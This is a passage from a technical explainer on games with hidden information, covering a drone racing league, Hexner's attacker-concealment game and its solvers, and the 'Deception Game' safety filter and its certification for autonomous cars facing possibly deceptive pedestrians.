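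The benefit of league training was clearest in simulation. Four drones that had trained together without a league avoided each other almost perfectly, but only because each had learned its own line round the track. When four copies of one of these policies raced each other, they completed about 60 per cent of the course on average. Four copies of the league policy completed about 90 per cent, but eight copies completed 56 per cent. Policies that had trained alone still took the most first places, because they flew fastest when they did not crash. A designer who cares only about winning may prefer a less robust policy.

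On a real 75-metre track, the league policy raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, at up to 22 metres per second. In five one-on-one races, the drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53 per cent of the course on average. When he raced three autonomous drones at once, they completed 92 per cent on average and he completed 58 per cent. Schaepper usually trailed and crashed while taking risks to catch up, so the races seldom tested how the drones respond to a skilled pilot ahead of them. The drones also received everyone's position and speed from a motion-capture system, while he flew using an onboard camera. Neither Schaepper, who was trying to win, nor the simulated rivals, which had learned to race well, had trained to find the league policy's weaknesses.

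## An attacker that conceals its target

In one of Karthikeyan and Pant's test games, a team hid its destination from an adversary, and both sides learned by trial and error. For some two-player games, mathematicians can calculate when such hiding helps and how long it should last. In a game with one-sided information, both players see every move, but only the attacker knows which of several targets it is heading for. The defender knows the possible targets and their probabilities. The game is zero-sum, unlike the driving cases, because the theory of hidden aims is far more complete for zero-sum games than for general-sum ones.

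### Waiting for the right moment

Hexner analysed the standard example in *A differential game of incomplete information* (1979). In a one-dimensional version, both players start at 0 on a line and control their own speed for one unit of time. The target $\theta$ is at $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. The attacker minimises and the defender maximises

$$J = (x_1(1)-\theta)^2 + \tfrac14\int_0^1 u_1^2\,dt - (x_2(1)-\theta)^2 - \int_0^1 u_2^2\,dt .$$

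The attacker therefore wants to finish closer to the target than the defender does, and moving costs the defender four times as much.

If the attacker goes straight for the target, its first movement shows which side the target is on, and the defender has almost the whole game left to follow it. If the attacker waits at 0, it acts the same way for both targets and the defender learns nothing. The defender should then wait too, because a step in either direction is as likely to be wrong as right. But waiting leaves the attacker less time to reach the target.

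Suppose the attacker reveals itself with time $s$ left. If a player with effort weight $r$ then covers a distance $y$ at constant speed, its loss is $ry^2/s$ for effort plus $(1-y)^2$ for the distance remaining. The total is smallest at $y = s/(r+s)$, where it equals $r/(r+s)$.

| Attacker reveals itself at | Attacker's own cost | Defender's own cost | Difference, $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
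| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.57 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In this case, the best time for the attacker to reveal its target is exactly halfway through the game. In general, it should do so when $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$ units of time are left, or immediately if the game is shorter than that. If the attacker is penalized more than the defender for moving, it should never reveal its target, because it would lose the race once the defender knew where it was going.

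*State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the players move in a plane and control their acceleration. It gives the critical time as 0.4 in a game of length 1, and their later work gives it as 0.5. If the final distances have a weight of 1, the critical time in continuous time is 0.47. Their players decide only every 0.1 units of time, so small differences in how a program approximates the motion could account for both figures.

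### Splitting a belief

An attacker can also reveal part of what it knows by acting at random. Let $p$ be the defender's probability that the target is on the right, currently 0.5. Suppose the attacker leans right with probability 0.8 if the target is on the right and 0.2 if it is on the left. A defender who knows these probabilities raises $p$ to 0.8 after a lean to the right and lowers it to 0.2 after a lean to the left.

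The attacker controls how much the defender learns by choosing the probabilities. It cannot shift the defender's belief in its favour on average, because the two new beliefs still average 0.5. A process with this property is called a martingale. According to *Games with incomplete information in continuous time and for continuous types* (2012), the informed player has to reveal its information sparingly and use random strategies to hide that it is doing so.

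Let $V(t,x,p)$ be the attacker's expected cost from state $x$ at time $t$ when the defender's belief is $p$ and both play optimally. The belief is public, because the attacker sees everything the defender sees and can calculate it too. Over a short time step $\tau$,

$$V(t,x,p) = \operatorname{Vex}_p\Big[\min_{u_1}\max_{u_2}\big\{V(t+\tau,\,x+\tau f,\,p) + \tau\,\textstyle\sum_i p_i L_i\big\}\Big],$$

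where $L_i$ is the running cost if the attacker has target $i$. The expression in square brackets is the cost if the attacker acts the same way for every target during this step, so that the belief stays at $p$. The operator $\operatorname{Vex}_p$ replaces it with its convex hull, the highest convex function of $p$ that nowhere rises above it.

With two targets, the attacker's cost can be plotted as a curve against the belief, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the bracketed expression forms a hump, low at both ends and high in the middle. The attacker can pick a point on the curve on each side of the current belief, then randomise so that the belief moves to one or the other. Its expected cost is the height, at the current belief, of the straight line between the two points. Under a hump, this line lies below the curve, so randomising lowers the expected cost. Over a valley, every such line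 lies above the curve, so the attacker should reveal nothing. The value must therefore be convex, because the attacker could lower its expected cost by randomising across any remaining hump.

If the informed player maximises instead, the value is concave. When both players have private types, the value is convex in the beliefs about one player and concave in those about the other, as *Differential games with asymmetric information and without Isaacs condition* (2014) describes.

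A player can do better by partly revealing their type than by hiding it or revealing it completely. In a zero-sum version of the beer-quiche game, a standard example in game theory, a player is tough with probability 1/3 and weak otherwise. The player knows their type and orders beer or quiche to maximise their payoff, and an opponent then decides whether to bully them. Ordering the same thing whatever their type, or revealing their type completely, gives the player at best $-1/3$ on average. The best policy is to order beer always when tough and a quarter of the time when weak. An opponent who sees beer then believes the player is tough with probability 2/3, just high enough to make the opponent indifferent about bullying, and the player's average payoff rises to $-1/6$.

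### Why the attacker reveals everything at once

In Hexner's game the curve starts as a valley and later becomes a hump. A player who does not steer for the true target steers for the average of the two possible targets. This leaves player $i$ worse off by $4p(1-p)\,d_i$ per unit of time than steering for the true target would, where $d_i = r_i/(r_i+s)^2$ in the one-dimensional version. The factor $4p(1-p)$ measures the defender's uncertainty and runs from 0, when the defender is certain, to 1 at $p = 0.5$. At the start $d_1$ is 0.16 and $d_2$ is 0.25, so hiding harms the defender more than the attacker. By the end $d_1$ is 4 and $d_2$ is 1, so hiding harms the attacker more.

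Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2008), in *On a continuous time game with incomplete information*, proved a formula that turns this comparison into a policy. For games with no moving state, the value is

$$V(t_0,p_0) = \min\ \mathbb E\int_{t_0}^{T} H(t,p(t))\,dt ,$$

where the minimum covers all the ways that the belief can evolve as a martingale and end in certainty, and $H(t,p)$ is the cost per unit of time if both players act on the belief $p$ alone. Once the costs that do not depend on the belief are set aside, Hexner's game has this form, with $H = 4p(1-p)(d_1-d_2)$.

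The average uncertainty of a martingale can only fall. The attacker should therefore preserve all of it while $d_1$ is below $d_2$ and remove all of it when $d_1$ becomes larger. If the difference changes sign several times, the attacker has to compare running totals, because the defender cannot unlearn the target. The critical time is

$$t_r = \arg\min_t \int_0^t \big(d_1(s) - d_2(s)\big)\,ds .$$

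In 2024, Ghimire and colleagues added a rule that the attacker must stay at least 0.05 units from the defender. Waiting and then going straight for the target could break this rule, so the attacker instead made random deceptive moves while staying clear of the defender. It tended to conceal its target most when it started about equally far from both possible targets.

### The defender's separate problem

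These calculations give the attacker's policy but not the defender's. In them, the defender answers each action in the most damaging way, but a real defender must act before seeing the attacker's next action and without knowing the target.

The defender can solve a related problem called the dual game. For each possible target, it keeps a benchmark, the cost an attacker with that target would incur by responding optimally to the defender's equilibrium policy. The defender then randomises to minimise the largest amount by which an attacker with any of these targets could beat its benchmark. In Hexner's game, the defender's solution is to copy the attacker, steering for the average target until the attacker reveals its target and then for the true one.

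### Two actions instead of infinitely many

A program that treats such a game like poker has to consider every action of both players. With $U$ actions each and $K$ time steps, there are $U^{2K}$ possible courses of play, and continuous controls make $U$ infinite. An attacker may have only two targets but can accelerate in any direction. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) points out that poker is often the reverse, with many possible hands and few bets.

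This helps because a line under a hump in the graph touches the curve at two points, and each point needs only one action. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with $I$ targets, the attacker never needs to randomise over more than $I$ actions at a time, and the defender never needs more than $I+1$. The number of courses of play falls to $I^K$ for the attacker's problem and $(I+1)^K$ for the defender's, or 1,024 and 59,049 with two targets and ten steps. The result assumes that the motion has no random disturbances, which would prevent the attacker from setting the belief precisely.

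Their solver, CAMS, works backwards from the end of the game. At each time step, it samples many pairs of states and beliefs. For each pair, it looks for the best $I$ actions and the probabilities with which each type of attacker should choose them. It then trains a neural network that is convex in the belief on the resulting values, and moves one step earlier. Errors accumulate, and the computation needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers also solved the game with longer time steps and used the result to correct the finer solution, which cut the running time for a ten-step Hexner game from 27.6 to 10.9 hours on one H100 processor.

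They compared CAMS with several other solvers, including CFR+ and DeepCFR, which are from the family of methods behind strong poker programs. In a one-step game, the solvers that choose from a fixed list of actions took longer as the list grew from 16 to 144 actions, while CAMS's running time did not change. In a four-step game, CAMS took 17 hours and came much closer to the known equilibrium than DeepCFR, which took 29 hours with 9 actions and 34 with 16. Part of DeepCFR's error must come from having so few actions to choose from. JPSPG, which handles continuous actions, took 24 hours and was also less accurate than CAMS. CAMS still made errors in ten-step games, where its attackers revealed themselves at 0.60 on average, about one step too late.

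A solver that knows the dynamics and plans from a single starting state can calculate all 1,024 paths, which took five minutes on a laptop. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* cut the time to under a minute by solving for the attacker's signals separately from its steering. An outer loop adjusts the probabilities of the signals, and for each set of probabilities the Riccati equations give the best controls.

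The attacker can then re-solve the rest of the game at every step, which takes about 72 milliseconds on average. In a simulated drone landing with two possible landing zones and random disturbances to the defender's speed, re-solving lowered the attacker's cost by an average of 0.105 over 1,600 runs. The standard deviation was 0.37, so re-solving probably raised the cost in many runs.

### A football play

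Ghimire and colleagues also modelled an American football play with 11 players on each side. Only the offence knows whether it will run with the ball through the middle or throw it. Each player controls their acceleration at ten moments. When opponents come close, the model blends their velocities and reduces their ability to accelerate, to represent a tackle. Even with only ten values per control, a full search would involve about $10^{440}$ courses of play, whereas the new method took 30 minutes on a laptop.

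The offence moved the same way for both plays during the first 0.5 seconds. Its later movements resembled real tactics, such as faking a run and going wide. The researchers compare the 0.5 seconds with a coaching estimate that a defence needs about a second to recognise a play. This is weak evidence of realism, since the two figures differ by a factor of two and the 0.5 seconds depends on the chosen costs. The model also doesn't simulate the ball's flight. A throw is more successful the further upfield any offensive player gets, even if defenders surround that player.

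To check the policies, the researchers trained a best response for each side. The measured exploitability fell during training, and switching to the best responses changed the movements only slightly. As in the racing tests, a poorly trained best response would make the policies look less exploitable than they are.

### Where the argument needs opposed interests

The convexity argument needs a single value for each state and belief. A zero-sum game has one, but at an unmarked intersection each driver has a separate value, and there may be several equilibria. A driver can't tell what they would gain by revealing a little information without knowing which equilibrium will follow, so there is no single value function whose convex envelope can be taken.

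The inner step, where the attacker minimises and the defender maximises, also uses only the attacker's cost. If the defender had its own aims, the attacker would have to predict its response from the defender's cost function and belief.

A less obvious problem is that the calculation treats the attacker as a leader who tells the defender how it will randomise. In a zero-sum game with a value, this disclosure doesn't hurt the attacker, who has no reason to depart from the announced odds. For example, the weak player in the beer-quiche game expects $-1$ from either order. In a general-sum game, a player may have a reason to abandon those odds, as Cruz's leader does.

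The dual game also fails in general-sum games, because it relies on swapping the order in which the players minimise and maximise a shared cost. Without the dual game, a solver has to find both players' policies together. For general-sum differential games, *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* (2015) considers Nash equilibrium payoffs only when both players have the same information.

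Bayes' rule still applies, and beliefs still form a martingale if the observer knows the other player's policy. But the players may have no reason to hide when both gain from being understood, as in Soltanian and Zhang's intersection tests.

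## A car and a pedestrian who may be deceiving it

A designer who only wants to prevent collisions can avoid the difficulty of general-sum games, where each player has a separate value, by making the car's safety the only payoff. The car then follows a security policy, which maximises its safety on the assumption that the pedestrian minimises it, whatever the real person wants. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes such policies less cautious by letting the car learn about the pedestrian during the encounter, while allowing for the possibility that the pedestrian is misleading it.

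### Worst-case safety and the safety filter

The analysis starts with a failure set, the states that the car must never enter, such as those in which it hits the person or leaves the road. A function $g(x)$ measures the safety margin and is negative only in the failure set. If $f$ gives the state one time step later, the value function satisfies the discrete Isaacs equation

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u_1}\min_{u_2} V\big(f(x,u_1,u_2)\big)\Big\}.$$

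$V(x)$ is the smallest margin that ever occurs if the car acts as well as possible and the person acts as harmfully as possible. The safe set contains every state where $V(x) \ge 0$. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) stresses the order of the two choices, since a state is safe only if a single car policy avoids failure against every opponent policy.

Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a line where a person may step out and stay in its path. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so from a speed of $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. If the margin is the distance left before the line, then $V = d - v^2/10$. At 15 metres per second and 20 metres from the line, the current margin is 20, but $V$ is $-2.5$. Even if the car brakes fully now, it will stop 2.5 metres past the line and hit the person if they step out.

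A safety filter uses $V$ to check the actions of an ordinary planner. It allows an action if the next state would be safe, and otherwise switches to the safest available action. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the filter lets the planner hold 15 metres per second at 24.5 metres, because $V$ would be 0.5 at the next step. At 23.5 metres, $V$ would be $-0.5$ at the next step, so the filter brakes.

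*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this switching filter as the least restrictive kind in principle, but if the planner keeps heading for the edge of the safe set, the filter may switch on and off rapidly and make the motion erratic. The paper also describes an alternative that uses a control barrier function to limit how fast the margin may shrink as it approaches zero. The filter then makes the smallest change to the planned action that respects this limit, so the motion is smoother. Finding a suitable function is difficult, and many valid ones protect only part of the largest safe set.

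### Why guarding against everything makes a car timid

In the main example of Hu and colleagues, a car approaches a person crossing the road and does not know whether the person is on foot or riding a Segway. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway rider can reach 8, but in the model only towards one side of the road. A robust planner guards against both types throughout the encounter.

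Suppose the person is 8 metres from the car's path, on the side from which a rider could reach it. A pedestrian would need four seconds to get there, and a rider would need one. The car is 22.5 metres from the crossing line and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it would arrive in 1.5 seconds, well before a pedestrian. But a rider could get there first, so the filter brakes. As the car slows, it needs more time to pass, which gives even a pedestrian time to block it. The car may then stay stopped for as long as anyone is nearby, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

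The robust planner assumes that the car will learn nothing more during the encounter, which is why Hu and colleagues compare this usual approach to open-loop control. But if the car brakes at once and learns half a second later that the person is on foot, it can release the brakes and still pass more than two seconds before a pedestrian could reach its path.

### Adding the belief to the state

The Deception Game adds the car's belief $b$ to the physical state, so the full state is $z = (x, b)$. The update rule for the belief becomes part of the dynamics, which together take $z$ to $F(z,u_1,u_2)$. Each type $\theta$ has a set of possible actions $U_\theta$, and at each step the person may take only actions that fit a type whose probability is at least a threshold $\epsilon_\theta$:

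$$\hat U(z) = \bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\epsilon_\theta} U_\theta(x), \qquad V(z) = \min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u_1}\min_{u_2\in \hat U(z)} V\big(F(z,u_1,u_2)\big)\Big\}.$$

The full version also requires the car to reach its destination, and allows for bounded noise in the motion and the observations. Hu and colleagues call the restriction on the person the inference hypothesis. It assumes that before a person does something only a rider could do, the car will have seen enough to consider a rider plausible. If this assumption always holds and the encounter starts where $V(z) \ge 0$, the car has a policy that is certain to reach the destination without a failure.

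The car uses Bayes' rule, with a bell-shaped distribution of speeds for each type, centred on the middle of its range. Let $s$ be the person's speed towards the side that a rider can reach. The centres are then 0 for a pedestrian and 4 for a rider. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 4, a value chosen here for illustration, each observation multiplies the odds that the person is a pedestrian by

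$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(s-4)^2 - s^2}{2\times 4^2}\right) = \exp(0.5 - 0.25s).$$

The table starts from even odds and uses a threshold of 0.2.

| Person's movement | Change in the odds of a pedestrian | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s away from that side | × 2.72 | Rider below threshold after 2 observations |
| Standing still | × 1.65 | Rider below threshold after 3 observations |
| 2 m/s towards that side | × 1.00 | Belief stays at 0.5 |
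| 4 m/s towards that side | × 0.61 | Pedestrian below threshold after 3 observations |

Someone who wants to keep the car unsure whether they are a pedestrian or a rider can move towards that side at exactly 2 metres per second, which is fast for a pedestrian and slow for a rider. Alternating between standing still and moving at 4 metres per second also works, because the two effects cancel. Either way, the car must keep guarding against a dash at 8 metres per second.

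In the previous section, the attacker could not shift the defender's belief in a chosen direction on average, because the defender knew the attacker's policy. Here, a deceiver can shift the car's belief this way because the car's update rule does not account for deception. The safety analysis remains valid because it treats this rule as part of the dynamics and allows the opponent to choose movements for their effect on the belief. The analysis is also somewhat conservative because, while both types are plausible, the modelled person may move like a pedestrian at one step and like a rider at the next, which no real person could do.

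The car can also influence the belief. In one simulated encounter, the person switched between the two kinds of movement for 4.4 seconds to hide their type. The car then steered left. To stay in its way, the person had to move in the direction a rider cannot go, which revealed that they were on foot. Since a pedestrian can return at only 2 metres per second, the car turned right and passed in front. Sadigh's probing cars received a separate reward for information, but this car probes only when the information improves its worst-case result.

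The inference hypothesis can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive the car. Suppose a rider stands at the kerb for three observations and then sets off at 8 metres per second. By then the car has stopped guarding against riders, so its model does not cover the first moment of the dash. After one observation at that speed, the belief returns to 0.5 and the car guards against riders again, but it may already have committed to passing. A lower threshold reduces this risk and makes the car more cautious. At a threshold of zero, the method becomes the robust planner.

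### When a computer can solve the game exactly

Hu and colleagues first tested a version small enough to solve accurately on a grid. It had five variables: three for the car, one for a person who could move only along a line, and one for the belief. They ran 1,000 random scenarios with each of four planners, including an optimistic planner that guarded only against the most probable type and a contingency planner that guarded against every type above the probability threshold but did not plan for a discarded type becoming plausible again. In half of the results in the table, the person broke the inference hypothesis by taking actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05, although the car had planned with a threshold of 0.2.

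| Planner | Failures, person fits model | Average time | Failures, person breaks model | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the pedestrian behaved as the model assumed, the Deception Game planner was as safe as the robust planner and took a quarter less time. It was only 5 per cent slower than the optimistic planner. When the pedestrian did not behave as assumed, the Deception Game planner failed about as often as the contingency planner (33 failures against 37, a difference well within chance). Only the robust planner still had no failures. The Deception Game planner saves time by relying on its inference about the pedestrian, so it loses protection when that inference is wrong.

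### Training an adversary for larger problems

A more realistic version gives the car five state variables and the person two, with two possible types and nine possible destinations, for a total of 18 variables. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, puts the practical limit for grids at seven variables.

Hu and colleagues therefore approximated the solution with ISAACS, the adversarial training method of Hsu and colleagues. It trains three neural networks. A critic estimates the safety value $Q$ of a pair of actions, one policy controls the car, and an adversary controls whatever might cause a failure, here the person. After each simulated step to a new state $x'$, a program moves the critic's estimate towards the target

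$$(1-\gamma)\,g(x') + \gamma\min\big\{g(x'),\ Q(x', u_1', u_2')\big\},$$

where both policies supply the next actions $u_1'$ and $u_2'$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this becomes the Isaacs equation, with learned actions instead of the exact maximum and minimum. The program then adjusts the car's policy to raise $Q$ and the adversary's to lower it. It updates the adversary more often, so that the adversary can respond to the car's latest policy. It also keeps the most successful past policies on both sides and draws adversaries from that list, so that the car doesn't adapt to just one. For the Deception Game, the simulator updates the car's belief at each step and replaces any forbidden action by the person with a permitted one.

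This kind of training is not guaranteed to find the worst case. *MAGICS* (2024) treats the critic and the two policies as three players in a general-sum game and proves that its version converges locally to a Stackelberg equilibrium, but local convergence does not show that the adversary has found the most harmful behaviour.

Hsu and colleagues measured the errors on a five-variable model of a small robot car, which could still be solved on a grid of 91 million points. The critic wrongly classified states as safe at a rate of 1.4 per cent and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4 per cent. Against the exact worst-case disturbance, the learned policy failed from 10.4 per cent of the states where the exact policy stayed safe. The learned adversary was weaker than the exact one, so simulations with it wrongly predicted safety in 12 per cent of the states where the car's policy could fail.

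A more recent network, which Kokolakis and colleagues trained for worst-case games, has similar errors. In a test with three state variables, its safe and unsafe labels matched those of a full grid solution at roughly 92 per cent of the points. The network can update a slice of the safe set in 0.16 seconds when obstacles change, while a full grid solution takes about 15 seconds.

For this reason, Hsu and colleagues use a filter that checks each planned action by simulation while the car is driving, rather than relying on the learned value. The filter simulates the action followed by the learned safety policy, calculates a region containing every state that any allowed disturbance could lead to, and accepts the action only if this region contains no failure. Looking 50 steps ahead, it kept the car safe in every test, compared with 99 per cent of tests for a filter that simulated only the learned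 adversary and 94 per cent for one that used the sign of the learned value. The check suits small disturbances better than people, because 50 steps is five seconds, in which a Segway rider could travel 40 metres, so the car would have to treat most of the road as occupied.

### Results with 18 variables

Hu and colleagues tested each planner in another 1,000 scenarios against four kinds of simulated person. The first had learned to exploit the car's belief but stayed within the inference hypothesis. The second used the same policy without that restriction. The third had learned to cause collisions without considering the car's belief, and the last walked or rode to a destination with some random variation. The table gives the failure rate and, in brackets, the share of runs that either failed or exceeded the ten-second limit.

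| Simulated person | Optimistic | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, fits model | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Deceptive, breaks model | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Hostile, ignores belief | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Heading for a destination | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

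The last row is closest to everyday traffic and best supports the method. The robust planner finished late or not at all in more than half of these runs, while the Deception Game planner nearly always arrived safely. In the second row, where the deceptive pedestrian violated the inference hypothesis, the Deception Game planner's failure rate rose from 5.7 to 36.4 per cent, more than four times that of the robust planner.

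The robust planner also failed more often against the restricted deceiver than against the unrestricted one. The unrestricted deceiver can do anything the restricted one can, so this could not happen if both were true worst cases. The table therefore compares the planners against particular learned opponents and does not measure how badly each could fail.

The same approach can use a neural motion predictor instead of Bayes' rule. A designer can run such a predictor but cannot write it down as equations, and Wang and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning for systems of this kind. Hu and colleagues used a network that predicts 64 possible paths for another car, which brings the number of variables to 200. In simulations of one intersection, the other car made small movements that sharply changed the predictions. A planner that relied on each new prediction crashed, while the Deception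 Game planner slowed down early and got through. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't provide a failure rate.

### Certifying the learned filter

Hu turned the learned policy into a safety filter in June 2026 and reported results for 1,000 runs against a deceptive person. The filter was safe in 94.3 per cent of runs and had a completion rate of 99.8 per cent, compared with 77.7 and 37.6 per cent for a filter that ignored beliefs. The safety figures match the first row of the 2023 table. The completion rates also match it, to within rounding, if only runs that exceeded the time limit count as incomplete, so the 2026 results appear to restate the earlier ones. If failures also count as incomplete, the completion rates are 94.1 and 15.4 per cent.

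The new contribution is a way to certify how often the filter fails. It relies on a condition from Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. A designer draws $N$ starting states at random, simulates a run from each and counts the failures $k$. If the true failure rate were $\epsilon$, the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer would be the left side of

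$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\,\epsilon^{j}\ \le\ \beta .$$

With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure rate is at most the smallest $\epsilon$ that satisfies the condition. With no failures, the left side is $(1-\epsilon)^N$. A thousand runs without a failure, like those in the five-variable test, therefore show only that the rate is at most 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

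Conformal prediction leads to the same condition. It gives every test run a score, here the smallest safety margin in that run, and uses the ranking of these scores to predict how a new run drawn in the same way will compare. It needs no assumption about the distribution of the scores. Lin and Bansal proved that this method and an older one from optimisation give the same bound. Their condition also lets a designer accept a few failures in return for a larger certified set. In a problem with three vehicles, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent made the set 45 per cent larger.

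Hu simulated 20,000 ten-second runs from states where the learned value was at least 0.1, and found 438 failures, or 2.19 per cent. With $\beta = 10^{-5}$, the condition certifies a failure rate of at most 2.66 per cent. Dividing the runs by whether the person ever acted outside the inferred set shows where the failures come from.

| During the run | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
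| Person stayed within the inferred set | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Person left the inferred set | 475 | 338 | 71% |

Requiring a larger margin everywhere is one way to certify a higher level of safety. Raising the minimum learned value from 0.1 to 0.7 brought the certified level to 98.7 per cent, but the filter then rejected many states that it could have handled.

Hu's alternative is to exclude the states where the inference is likely to fail. He trained a classifier on a million simulated encounters to predict from the starting state whether the person would stay within the inferred set throughout. It rejected 4.67 per cent of test states. Another 20,000 runs, all from accepted states, produced 107 failures, which gives a certified bound of 99.21 per cent. The person had left the inferred set in 101 of these failures, so a better classifier could remove most of them. A poor classifier would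 lead to more failures and a weaker bound, but the certificate would still be valid because the new runs test whatever states it accepts.

The higher figure does not mean that the car became safer in the excluded states. If an encounter begins in one of them, the car has to hand control to a human driver or use a more conservative filter, and the certificate does not cover what happens next. A driver who takes over seconds before reaching a pedestrian may do worse than the filter.

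The bound is also an average over the starting states, so a small group of states could lead to failure every time and still fit within the remaining 0.79 per cent. Even that rate would be far too high if people on the street behaved like the simulated deceiver, because it would mean a 55 per cent chance of at least one failure over 100 independent encounters.

### One opponent at a time

In all these runs, the pedestrian followed a single policy from adversarial training. Hu states that the certificate bounds the probability of failure against that fixed policy and is not a worst-case guarantee over all opponents. More runs would bring the bound closer to the observed failure rate for this opponent, but they would not bound the probability of failure against a different one.

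Hu argues that the test is still useful because a less aggressive person will usually cause no more failures than a trained adversary. That is reasonable for ordinary pedestrians, but not for someone who finds a weakness the adversary missed. The learned adversary in the robot-car test missed some real failures, and attackers trained against finished Go programs found weaknesses that earlier attackers had not. A designer could freeze the filter, train a new adversary against it and repeat the certification, but the new certificate would cover only that adversary.

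The certificate also assumes that the filter does not change the distribution of encounters. The simulated runs already include one opponent's reactions to the filter, but people may respond differently if a designer later adjusts it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem in which new data lead to a new safety distance, which changes the car's behaviour, which changes the data.

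Suppose that when a car keeps a distance of $r$ metres, it needs $0.5 + 0.4r$ metres to allow for 95 per cent of pedestrians' movements. If the car starts at 0.5 metres and repeatedly resets its distance to the amount needed, the distance rises to 0.70, 0.78 and 0.81, and settles at 0.83. If people reacted more strongly, so that the formula were $0.5 + 1.2r$, the distance would grow without limit. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives conditions under which this kind of repeated adjustment converges.

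Even if a learning process converges, some of the policies it produces before then may be unsafe. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one earlier method guarantees only convergence, and another guarantees only an average level of safety over the long run. Its method limits how much the scores can change after each update and accounts for that change in the next bound. This suits people who adjust gradually to a car's behaviour. But someone who behaves normally while a company collects its data, and differently afterwards, can exceed any limit estimated from those data.
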